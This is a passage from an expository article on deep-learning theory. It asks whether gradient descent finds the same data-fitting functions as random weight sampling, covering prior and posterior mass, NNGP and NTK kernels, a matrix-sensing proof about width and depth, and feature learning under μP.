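# Functions that gradient descent finds and random weight sampling would almost never produce

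## Two ways to choose a network that fits the data

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights defines a function from inputs to outputs. In supervised learning, people look for weights that reproduce the labels in a training set, which is a collection of inputs with their correct labels. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so a huge number of weight settings fit the training set perfectly. These settings can give different outputs on almost any other input, so the network's behavior on new inputs depends on which setting the search finds.

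The standard search is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and optimizers such as Adam and Adagrad are variants of it. Guess and Check is a much cruder search that redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training set. It is hopeless for a network of practical size, but it is a clean benchmark because it returns a function often only if a large share of weight settings compute that function.

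One influential theory holds that gradient descent and random weight sampling find roughly the same data-fitting functions with roughly the same frequencies. On this view, the optimizer is mostly a fast substitute for random sampling, and the architecture and data explain what trained networks do. The theory fails in some cases, and defining a failure precisely requires three probabilities.

### Prior mass, posterior and optimizer probability

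Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave a name to the rule that assigns to each weight setting the function the network then computes: the parameter-function map. With $\Theta$ for the set of weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of functions the network can express,

$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta .$$

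Many weight settings land on the same function, and some functions collect vastly more of them than others.

Nobody can list a network's outputs on every possible image, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) treats two networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels to every input in a fixed training set and a fixed test set. Even under this coarse definition, with two possible labels and 100 test images, $2^{100}$ functions (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) fit the training set.

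The prior mass of a function $f$ is the probability that weights drawn at random from a fixed distribution $P_{\text{par}}$, typically a Gaussian, compute $f$:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the weight settings that produce $f$. It doesn't use any training data.

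The posterior brings in the training set $S$. It is the probability of $f$ among only those random draws that fit $S$, and Bayes' rule gives it as

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

Here $P(S|f)$ is 1 if $f$ labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. The denominator $P(S)$ is the total prior mass of all the functions that fit, which is the chance that a single random draw fits the data. A full run of Guess and Check amounts to one draw from this posterior, as Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* Since $P(S)$ is the same for every function, conditioning on the data eliminates the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If $f$ and $g$ both fit, and $f$ has a thousand times the prior mass of $g$, it also has a thousand times the posterior mass.

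The optimizer probability is the chance that training ends at $f$:

$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\Pr\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{end}}) = f \;\big|\; \theta_0, S\big)\Big] .$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the random starting weights and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ for the weights when the optimizer stops training on $S$. The inner probability is over the optimizer's randomness, such as the order in which it sees the examples, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random starts. Mingard and colleagues normally stop training after the first pass through the data that leaves no training example misclassified, and they discard runs that never reach that point. To estimate the probability, they train between ten thousand and a million networks from different random starts and count how often each function appears. The stopping rule, batch size and learning rate can all change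 $P_{\text{OPT}}$, so each training recipe has its own optimizer probability. None of these settings appears in the definition of the posterior.

### A toy case with three functions

Suppose a small network can express many functions, but only three of them, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, fit some training set. One of the functions that don't fit, $g$, answers "no" to every input. Someone measures the prior mass of each function and then trains the network 1,000 times. The numbers in this example are invented.

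| Function | Fits the data? | Prior mass | Posterior | Training runs ending there | Optimizer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | no | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ | yes | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.900 | 600 | 0.600 |
| $f_2$ | yes | $9.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.099 | 2 | 0.002 |
| $f_3$ | yes | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.001 | 398 | 0.398 |

The three prior masses add up to $P(S) = 10^{-6}$, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior column. Guess and Check would need about a million draws to find any fit and about a billion to find $f_3$, which training reaches in two runs out of five.

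The two methods roughly agree on $f_1$, which has probability 0.6 under training and 0.9 under the posterior, but they differ widely on the others. Training returns $f_3$ about 400 times as often as the posterior predicts, and $f_2$ about one-fiftieth as often. Although $f_2$ has 99 times the prior mass of $f_3$, training returns $f_3$ 199 times as often as $f_2$.

Mingard and colleagues also sketch a landscape with three functions that fit the data, but in theirs the function with the most volume in weight space also has the largest basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at that function. They argue heuristically that if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, any other influence on the optimizer would have to be enormously strong to reverse the ranking. In the toy case, $f_1$ has only 900 times the prior mass of $f_3$, so a weaker influence could reverse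 it.

### Why a tiny prior mass proves nothing

Any function specified in enough detail has a tiny prior mass, because so many functions share the total. The prior mass of $f_1$ is below one in a million, yet it is not odd that training finds it. The small prior mass of $f_3$, $10^{-9}$, is therefore not by itself evidence against it.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where the functions can be counted exactly. A yes-or-no function of seven bits assigns an answer to each of 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. Their average prior mass is one divided by that number, about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, for every architecture. The architecture determines how unevenly the mass is spread among the functions. In the networks studied, prior masses varied over some 38 orders of magnitude, and simple functions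 had the largest.

The figures for language models are far more extreme. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put the chance of drawing the trained Pythia 31M from its own starting distribution, to within a small tolerance in its output probabilities, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This estimate covers only the neighbourhood of one weight setting and excludes other settings with the same behaviour. Testing whether SGD departs from random sampling would also require a comparable figure for a different network that fits the same text equally well. When Scherlis and Belrose made such comparisons, the networks that overfit and generalized badly had smaller neighbourhoods, as the sampling theory predicts. They still think the literal claim, that training samples from the posterior, is likely false for real networks,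 and prefer a weaker version in which only the choice between separate low-error regions follows prior mass.

A divergence, then, is a large difference between the optimizer probability and the posterior for the same network and the same data. For a function $f$ that training returns surprisingly often, there must be rivals $g$, also fitting $S$, for which

$$\frac{P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)}{P_{\text{OPT}}(g|S)} \gg \frac{P(f)}{P(g)} .$$

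$P(S)$ has dropped out, so the test only requires comparing the prior mass of the function that training returns with the prior masses of other functions that fit the same data. In the most telling cases, those other functions have far more prior mass.

### Three forms of divergence

Training can reach a function with a low posterior, as it does with $f_3$. Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess and Check can generalize worse than gradient descent in a simplified model of a network, and they believe theirs is the first such proof. Training can also miss a function with a high posterior, as it does with $f_2$. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so if training finds one function with a probability above its posterior, it must find others with probabilities below theirs. But that shortfall can be spread over billions of functions that each have a low posterior. Training can therefore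 reach a low-posterior function without avoiding any particular high-posterior one.

The remaining form concerns features, the intermediate quantities that a network's hidden layers compute. Training can change these to suit the task, which is called feature learning. For large networks, researchers usually calculate the posterior by treating the network as infinitely wide, and the standard infinite-width description leaves out feature learning. Explaining why requires some background on kernel methods.

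A kernel method predicts the output for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs. A formula $k(x, x')$, called the kernel, scores how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these scores, $\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$. Fitting the labels means choosing the weights $\alpha_i$. The kernel is fixed before the labels are used, so the labels cannot change how similar two inputs are scored to be.

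The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is the distribution over functions that random weights give at infinite width. Each output of a network with random weights is a sum of contributions from the units in the last hidden layer. As the layers widen, the sum has more and more independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian. The outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks. The whole distribution follows from one kernel, $K(x,x')$, the average product of the network's outputs on $x$ and $x'$ over random weights, and a recursion computes it layer by layer. Conditioning on training labels then takes only linear algebra,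 without sampling or training any weights. With training inputs $X$ and noiseless numerical targets $Y$, the exact average prediction at $x$ under the infinitely wide network's posterior is $K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$.

The NNGP involves no gradient descent. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, does. When a gradient step corrects the output on a training input $x'$, it also shifts the output on every other input $x$, by an amount proportional to

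$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p} .$$

In an ordinary network, this quantity changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width, with the weights scaled in a standard way, it converges to a fixed kernel at random initialization and stays constant during training, so gradient training also becomes a kernel method. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved that a sufficiently wide network, trained to completion, makes the same predictions as regression with the NTK.

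The NNGP kernel describes the posterior, while the NTK describes the optimizer. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues derived the distribution over predictions that gradient descent produces at infinite width. This distribution is also Gaussian, but it generally differs from the NNGP posterior and isn't the posterior of any probabilistic model. The two distributions match exactly if training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the others at their random values. Mingard and colleagues write that gradient descent samples from the Bayesian posterior in the NTK regime, but the calculation by Lee, Xiao and colleagues contradicts this when the whole network is trained. Even so, the two kernels tend to give similar test accuracy.

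Neither kernel depends on the labels, so neither description includes feature learning. *Lecture notes: From Gaussian processes to feature learning* (2026) states that in the NNGP, the network's internal representations of the data do not depend on the training target. A trained network of ordinary width can have features that both descriptions lack, and proofs about kernels show that these features can determine what the network is able to learn. But a trained network that differs from the NNGP does not necessarily differ from the finite network's own posterior, because weights sampled from that posterior may also have task-specific features.

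### The agreement result of 2020

The strongest early evidence for the sampling theory came from Mingard and colleagues, in a 2020 preprint published in a journal the following year. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They trained it with SGD a million times and drew a million samples from the posterior. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples. They concluded that the posterior is the "first order determinant" of what SGD finds, with smaller differences that depend on the optimizer and its settings.

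The two percentages measure overlap, which is a weaker test than whether the probabilities agree. In the toy case, a million samples from each method would find all three functions, so both percentages would be 100% despite the 400-fold discrepancy on $f_3$. The better evidence is that the two probabilities of the leading functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function that fit the data had a posterior probability near $10^{-30}$.

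Mingard and colleagues computed this posterior with the NNGP, so the experiment compares trained networks of finite width with the posterior of an infinitely wide one. They chose wide layers to keep the approximation good. The NTK, which is supposed to describe gradient training, matched SGD less closely than the NNGP did. Ten million samples from the NTK missed functions that accounted for about a third of SGD's probability. Mingard and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the NTK's assumption of infinitely small steps may be responsible.

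The agreement also weakened when they made the task less regular. With 20% of the training labels randomized and 50 test images, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer probability. Finite sampling can produce low overlap when probability is spread over many functions. The difference in test error is harder to attribute to finite sampling, at 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for the posterior samples. The weaker agreement fits their heuristic argument, since random labels reduce the differences in prior mass that were supposed to dominate.

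The amount of data also seems to matter. The correlation between the two probabilities became considerably stronger when Mingard and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used different networks and a different method in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, and found that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

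## A proof that gradient descent can succeed where random sampling fails

The 2020 experiments compared estimated frequencies on particular datasets, so they could not settle whether sampling is ever provably worse than training. Alexander and colleagues settled this for a simplified model called matrix factorization by proving that, in a wide enough network, Guess and Check does no better on new inputs than a random draw that ignores the training data. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent does well on the same kind of problem. However, they also proved that Guess and Check works if the network is deep enough.

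### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

The learning problem is low-rank matrix sensing. There is a hidden matrix $W^*$ with $m$ rows and $m'$ columns, and the learner sees only $n$ numbers about it, each of the form

$$y_i = \langle A_i, W^*\rangle = \sum_{a,b} (A_i)_{ab}\,(W^*)_{ab} .$$

The learner knows the measurement matrices $A_i$. If each $A_i$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each measurement gives one entry of $W^*$, and the task is to fill in the missing entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so infinitely many matrices match all the measurements.

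The problem is solvable because $W^*$ has low rank. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and a rank-$r$ matrix is a sum of $r$ such matrices. A 5 by 5 matrix has 25 entries, but if its rank is one, it has only 9 free parameters. Fifteen measurements can then be enough to identify it, provided the learner is biased toward low-rank matrices. The training loss doesn't include this bias.

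In the terms of supervised learning, each $A_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its label. The learner picks a matrix $W$, which computes the function $A \mapsto \langle A, W\rangle$. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\langle A_i, W\rangle - y_i\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(W) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{B}}\big(\langle A, W\rangle - \langle A, W^*\rangle\big)^2 .$$

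$\mathcal{B}$ is an orthogonal basis for the space of matrices orthogonal to the measurements $A_i$. Since the function is linear, any $W$ that fits the data exactly is also correct on every linear combination of the $A_i$. The generalization loss therefore tests only the directions that the data do not constrain. This is a harder test than ordinary image classification, where test images resemble training images.

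The model builds $W$ out of $d$ weight matrices:

$$W = W_d\,\phi\big(W_{d-1}\cdots\phi(W_1)\cdots\big) .$$

Here $d$ is the depth, and the activation $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each entry. In the simplest case $\phi(x)=x$ and $d=2$, so $W = W_2W_1$. Alexander and colleagues keep the width $k$ of the hidden layers at least as large as the smaller dimension of $W^*$, so the architecture does not limit the rank of $W$. Under the prior, all weights are independent and scaled so that the entries of $W$ stay roughly the same size as the width grows. A random draw never matches real-valued labels exactly, so Guess and Check accepts the first draw whose training loss is below a tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$.

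### Why sampling fails in wide networks

In the simplest case, each entry of $W$ is a sum over the $k$ hidden units:

$$W_{ab} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (W_2)_{aj}\,(W_1)_{jb} .$$

As $k$ grows, the entries of $W$ become jointly Gaussian, as in the NNGP. At finite width, two entries in the same row are not independent, because they share the factors $(W_2)_{aj}$, but they are uncorrelated, because their other factors have independent random signs. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so $W$ tends to a matrix $W_{\text{iid}}$ whose entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance.

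To cover deeper and nonlinear models, Alexander and colleagues note that each column of $W$ is the output of an ordinary network on an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the NNGP limit applies. They also require an anti-symmetric activation, meaning $\phi(-x) = -\phi(x)$, as with tanh. Such a function averages to zero over a symmetric distribution, which keeps the correlation between columns at zero through every layer.

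The rest of the argument is geometric. A matrix of independent Gaussians with equal variance has no preferred direction, and its components along orthogonal directions are independent. The training loss depends only on the components of $W$ along the $A_i$. The generalization loss depends only on the components along $\mathcal{B}$, which are orthogonal to all of those. For $W_{\text{iid}}$ the two losses are therefore independent random variables, and keeping only the draws with low training loss leaves the distribution of the generalization loss exactly as it was. For the actual model, this gives

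$$P\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}<\epsilon_{\text{gen}} \,\big|\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}<\epsilon_{\text{train}}\big) - P\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}<\epsilon_{\text{gen}}\big) \;\xrightarrow[k\to\infty]{}\; 0 .$$

When the prior is Gaussian, the difference is $O(1/\sqrt{k})$, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. The NNGP kernel is zero for orthogonal measurement matrices, so the result of measuring one doesn't help predict the result of measuring another. Even if 24 of the 25 directions of a 5 by 5 matrix were measured, a wide enough model would predict the last one no better than chance.

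Random draws generalize poorly here. Suppose $W^*$ is a 5 by 5 matrix with norm one (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), there are 15 measurements, and the weights come from a standard Gaussian before scaling. The average generalization loss of $W_{\text{iid}}$ is then about 0.24, while a matrix of zeros would have a loss of about 0.04. Only a few draws in a million would have a loss below 0.01. Since fitting the data doesn't change these odds in the limit, the posterior probability of a loss below 0.01 is also a few in a million.

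The finite-width bound is weak in practice. If $p$ is the probability that a draw of $W_{\text{iid}}$ fits the data, the bound is

$$\frac{2c/\sqrt{k}}{p - c/\sqrt{k}}$$

for a constant $c$ that the theorem leaves unspecified. It has no content until $\sqrt{k}$ exceeds $c/p$. If one draw in a million fits, the width has to exceed $c^2 \times 10^{12}$. So the theorem establishes what happens eventually, and evidence about networks of moderate width has to come from experiments.

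### The guarantee for gradient descent

For the other half of the comparison, Alexander and colleagues rely on a theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*. It covers the linear model of depth two and assumes that the measurements have the restricted isometry property (RIP). This means that for every matrix $M$ up to some rank, the measurements roughly preserve its size:

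$$(1-\delta)\,\|M\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \langle A_i, M\rangle^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|M\|^2 .$$

Random Gaussian measurements satisfy this property with high probability if there are enough of them. The property guarantees that two different matrices of rank $r$ or less can't produce the same measurements, because their difference has rank at most $2r$ and so its measurements can't all be zero. $W^*$ is therefore the only matrix of rank $r$ or less that fits the data.

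Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, gradient descent from small random weights comes close to $W^*$ at any width at least as large as the rank of $W^*$. The error bound shrinks as $\alpha^{3/5}$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights, so making those weights ten times smaller cuts the bound about fourfold. The number of measurements the proof requires depends on the rank and dimensions of $W^*$ and does not grow with the width.

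The two theorems assume different weight distributions. The sampling theorem keeps the scale of the prior fixed as the width grows, while the gradient descent theorem requires the starting weights to shrink quickly, with a variance of order $k^{-27/2}$ or less. The advantage is therefore proven only for gradient descent from very small starting weights, not from a typical draw from the fixed prior, which would be much larger.

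### Why gradient descent finds low rank

The small start matters because of how the parts of $W$ grow. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces $\sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$, where the $u_r$ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the $v_r$. The singular value $\sigma_r \ge 0$ is the size of each piece, and the matrix's rank is the number of singular values above zero.

Suppose the learner observes the full matrix, the loss is $\tfrac12\|W_2W_1 - W^*\|^2$, and the pieces of $W_2W_1$ already point in the same directions as the pieces of $W^*$. Each piece then evolves separately. Let $s$ be the singular value of $W^*$ for one piece, and let $\sigma = ab$ be the current value, with $a$ the contribution from $W_2$ and $b$ the contribution from $W_1$. The loss for this piece is $\tfrac12(ab-s)^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

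$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab) .$$

Under these equations $a^2-b^2$ never changes. A balanced start, with $a=b$, therefore stays balanced, and $a^2 = b^2 = \sigma$. The product rule gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-\sigma) = 2\sigma\,(s-\sigma) .$$

While $\sigma$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$, so large pieces of $W^*$ grow much faster than small ones. From a starting value $\sigma_0$, the solution is

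$$\sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1+(s/\sigma_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/\sigma_0 - 1)}{2s},$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the piece is half learned. Take a matrix with two pieces, $s=1$ and $s=0.1$, both starting from $\sigma_0 = 10^{-6}$. The half-learned times are 6.9 and 57.6.

| Time $t$ | Piece with $s=1$ | Piece with $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.000004 |
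| 30 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |
| 58 | 1.00 | 0.052 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.01, $t=7$ takes 700 steps. For a long stretch in the middle of training, the learned matrix is almost exactly rank one, although the model could express any rank. Then a second piece appears, and the matrix's rank increases by one at a time.

The factorization causes this delay. If gradient descent adjusted the entries of $W$ directly, the equation would be $d\sigma/dt = s-\sigma$, and from a start near zero both pieces would be half learned at about $t=0.7$. But $W$ is a product of two weight matrices, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other, which introduces the extra factor of $\sigma$.

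Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the general equation, which holds for any depth $N$ and any smooth enough loss $\ell$, given very small steps and a balanced start:

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(W),\, u_rv_r^\top\big\rangle .$$

With $N=2$ and the fully observed loss, it reduces to the equation above. As the depth $N$ increases, the exponent $2-2/N$ rises towards 2, which slows the growth of small singular values even more relative to large ones. This matched their experiments, in which they hid most entries of a random 100 by 100 matrix of rank five. When few entries were visible, models of depth three and four recovered the matrix much better than a model of depth two. They doubt that any simple norm of the matrix can summarize this preference for low rank.

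The derivation of $2\sigma(s-\sigma)$ assumes a fully observed matrix and aligned pieces, and matrix sensing satisfies neither assumption. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) removes the need for alignment in the fully observed case. It proves that from a general, small enough starting point, the learned matrix passes close to the best rank-one approximation of the target, then the best rank-two approximation, and so on. *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2023) reports experiments with partial observations and depth-three models, in which the singular values again rose one at a time, each staying near its starting value until the previous one had reached its target.

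There is also a rough theoretical reason to expect the same behaviour in sensing. The gradient depends on the error $W - W^*$ only through the measurements. Under the RIP, the measurements distort low-rank errors very little, so while $W$ has low rank, training should proceed much as if the full matrix were visible. Once the large pieces of $W$ match $W^*$, the measurements fit and the gradient vanishes before the remaining singular values have time to grow. The rigorous proof is harder because the balance between the two weight matrices is less steady. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues found that the imbalance first rises and then levels off at a small value, and much of their proof is about controlling it.

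### Why depth makes sampling work

In their second theorem, Alexander and colleagues hold the width fixed and increase the depth $d$. They assume a linear activation, measurements that satisfy the RIP, and a hidden matrix of rank one and norm one. The prior is Gaussian, with the weights rescaled so that their product $W$ always has norm one. They prove that among draws with training loss below $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, the fraction whose generalization loss exceeds a constant times $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is $O(1/d)$, so almost every draw that fits the training data also generalizes when the model is deep enough.

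This happens because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, so it turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. Each further matrix stretches the ellipsoid again, and the ratio of its longest axis to the others grows exponentially. After enough multiplications the ellipsoid is long and thin, which means the product has one dominant singular value.

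Hanin and Paouris (2020) showed how fast this happens in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*. In a product of $N$ Gaussian matrices of size $n$ by $n$, the largest singular value exceeds the second by a factor of at least $e^{cN/n}$ with high probability, where $c$ is a positive constant and $N$ is well above $n\log n$. Their formula for the long-run growth rates implies that at $n=5$ the ratio grows by about 15% with each matrix, so it grows a thousandfold after about 50 matrices. At $n=100$, the same growth takes about 1,400 matrices.

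Depth and width therefore have opposite effects. For linear models with Gaussian weights, Alexander and colleagues cite an upper bound of $C(d-1)\sqrt{mm'/k}$, for some constant $C$, on the distance between the distribution of $W$ and that of a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. The bound guarantees near-independence only if the width grows faster than the square of the depth.

A product close to rank one generalizes well for the same reason that low-rank solutions are unique. If $W$ and $W^*$ both have rank one, their difference has rank at most two, so the RIP guarantees that the difference is small whenever its measurements are small. With probability $O(1/d)$, a draw is not close to rank one, mainly because the first or last weight matrix nearly cancels the dominant direction. Conditioning on a good fit could magnify these exceptions if good fits became rarer with depth, but they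 don't, because the product's dominant direction is uniformly random and a fixed fraction of directions lies close to $W^*$.

In this deep case the preference for low rank comes from the prior, as the sampling theory proposes, whereas in the wide case it comes from gradient descent. The prior helps here because the target has rank one, the rank that deep random products favour. The theorem doesn't cover targets of higher rank, for which an extremely deep prior would presumably favour too low a rank.

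### Experiments on small matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both results on 5 by 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements and eight trials per setting. To study width, they used models of depth two and drew 100 million random weight settings per trial, averaging the generalization loss over the draws that fit the measurements. Guess and Check got worse as the width increased, until it was no better than a random draw that ignored the data. Gradient descent generalized well at every width with linear and tanh activations. With Leaky ReLU, which isn't anti-symmetric, Guess and Check also got worse with width, and gradient descent did somewhat less well than with the other two activations. They had to leave out the more popular ReLU because it sets so many entries to zero that almost no draws fit.

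The depth experiments fixed the width at five, varied the depth from two to ten and drew a billion settings per trial. Guess and Check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent. Ten layers is still shallow by the theorem's standards, because at 15% growth per matrix, the gap between the top two singular values widens only about fourfold.

Both patterns also held with a uniform prior, with measurements that each reveal a single entry, and with a hidden matrix of rank two and 22 measurements. In the rank-two case, gradient descent generalized less well at larger depths. Alexander and colleagues found that its solutions had a lower effective rank than the true matrix. They attribute this to the small number of measurements, which let a matrix of too low a rank fit the data, so the preference for low rank can evidently hurt generalization.

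The width experiments counted any draw with a training loss below 0.02 as a fit. This tolerance was loose, so accepted draws were far from exact fits. For comparison, a matrix of zeros would have an average training loss of about 0.04 in this setup. The main depth experiments used a stricter tolerance of 0.0035.

The theorem on width has a related gap, which Alexander and colleagues acknowledge. It fixes the tolerance first and then lets the width grow, so it doesn't rule out that sampling would generalize at each width with some much smaller tolerance. They closed this gap only in the special case of a square matrix, a linear model of depth two, a Gaussian prior, and an all-zero hidden matrix. Closing it is difficult because the probability of a fit goes to zero along with the tolerance. A proof must therefore show that the ratio of two vanishing probabilities converges, as well as that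 the distribution of $W$ is close to Gaussian.

The two theorems are also only partly comparable. The width theorem requires an anti-symmetric activation, and the depth theorem requires a linear one. They also use different priors, because only the depth theorem rescales the product to norm one, although sampling also improved with depth in an experiment without the rescaling. The guarantee for gradient descent covers only linear models of depth two, so for tanh networks, the failure of sampling at large width is proven, but the evidence that gradient descent succeeds is experimental.

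## What trained networks can learn that infinitely wide networks cannot

In the matrix problem, widening the network removed the useful preferences from the prior. In ordinary networks, the standard infinite-width limits also rule out feature learning. Trained networks can provably learn some functions with a modest number of examples or hidden units, while any predictor with fixed features, such as the NNGP or the NTK, needs far more.

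### Why the hidden features stay fixed

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, in the scaling that leads to the NTK:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(h_j), \qquad h_j = u_j\cdot x .$$

All the weights start at random values of about size one. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the output from growing with width, because $n$ terms with random signs add up to about $\sqrt n$. The same factor appears in the gradient with respect to $h_j$, which is $v_j\phi'(h_j)/\sqrt n$, so a gradient step moves each hidden unit by only about $1/\sqrt n$. The output still changes noticeably, because every unit moves in the direction that reduces the loss and their contributions add up instead of cancelling. At width 10,000, each hidden unit moves by about 0.01 and changes the output by about 0.0001, for a total change of about 1. In the infinite-width limit, the network fits its data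 even though the change in each hidden unit shrinks to zero.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study the similarity between the hidden features of two inputs, $F(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_j \phi(h_j(x))\,\phi(h_j(x'))$. In the NTK limit, $F$ keeps its initial value after any fixed number of training steps. Pretraining therefore doesn't help. In a common form of transfer learning, people replace a trained network's output layer with one fitted to another task. The result depends on the old network only through $F$, which pretraining didn't change. Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. The NTK's vectors for US cities and states were essentially random, while networks that learned features separated the cities from the states.

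The NNGP's features stay fixed for a different reason. For given hidden layers, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian with covariances proportional to $F$, so the hidden layers affect the probability of the labels only through $F$. At infinite width, the law of large numbers makes $F$ the same for practically every random draw of the hidden layers. These draws therefore all give the labels the same probability, and conditioning on the labels changes only the distribution of the last layer.

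### An infinite-width limit that keeps feature learning

Infinitely wide networks can still learn features under mean-field scaling, which divides the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ and multiplies the learning rate by $n$. The gradient at each hidden unit is then about $1/n$, but the larger learning rate compensates, so each unit moves by about 1 at any width $n$.

For deeper networks, Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which allows feature learning in the limit of infinite width. In a network of width $n$, the output weights start at about $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. The effective learning rate grows like $n$ in the first layer, stays constant in the middle layers and shrinks like $1/n$ in the last. The default settings in common software have no feature-learning limit. A step on the last layer alone changes the output by about $n$ times the learning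 rate, so the learning rate has to shrink like $1/n$ to keep the output from diverging. At that rate, the change in the hidden units during training shrinks to zero as the network widens. This describes only the limit, so finite networks with default settings can still learn features.

Yang and Hu also proved that a network's infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, never both. The theorem covers every scheme that sets the initial weights, multipliers and learning rate to powers of $n$, except those in which the values blow up or the function never changes. It assumes a tanh activation or a smooth version of ReLU, and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

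The feature-learning limit has been computed exactly for Word2Vec and for a task of recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both, it performed better than the NTK and finite networks, though the finite networks came closer to its performance as their width increased. Because the limit takes a lot of computation, these experiments used very shallow or linear networks.

This limit has no posterior to compare with the result of training. At the start, its output is zero for every input, because a sum of $n$ random terms divided by $n$ averages out to zero, and after each training step the function is deterministic. Yang and Hu conclude that this limit, unlike the NNGP, is incompatible with any Bayesian perspective.

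### A lower bound for fixed features

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) briefly shows how much a predictor loses if its features can't adapt, using an argument that goes back at least to the early 1990s.

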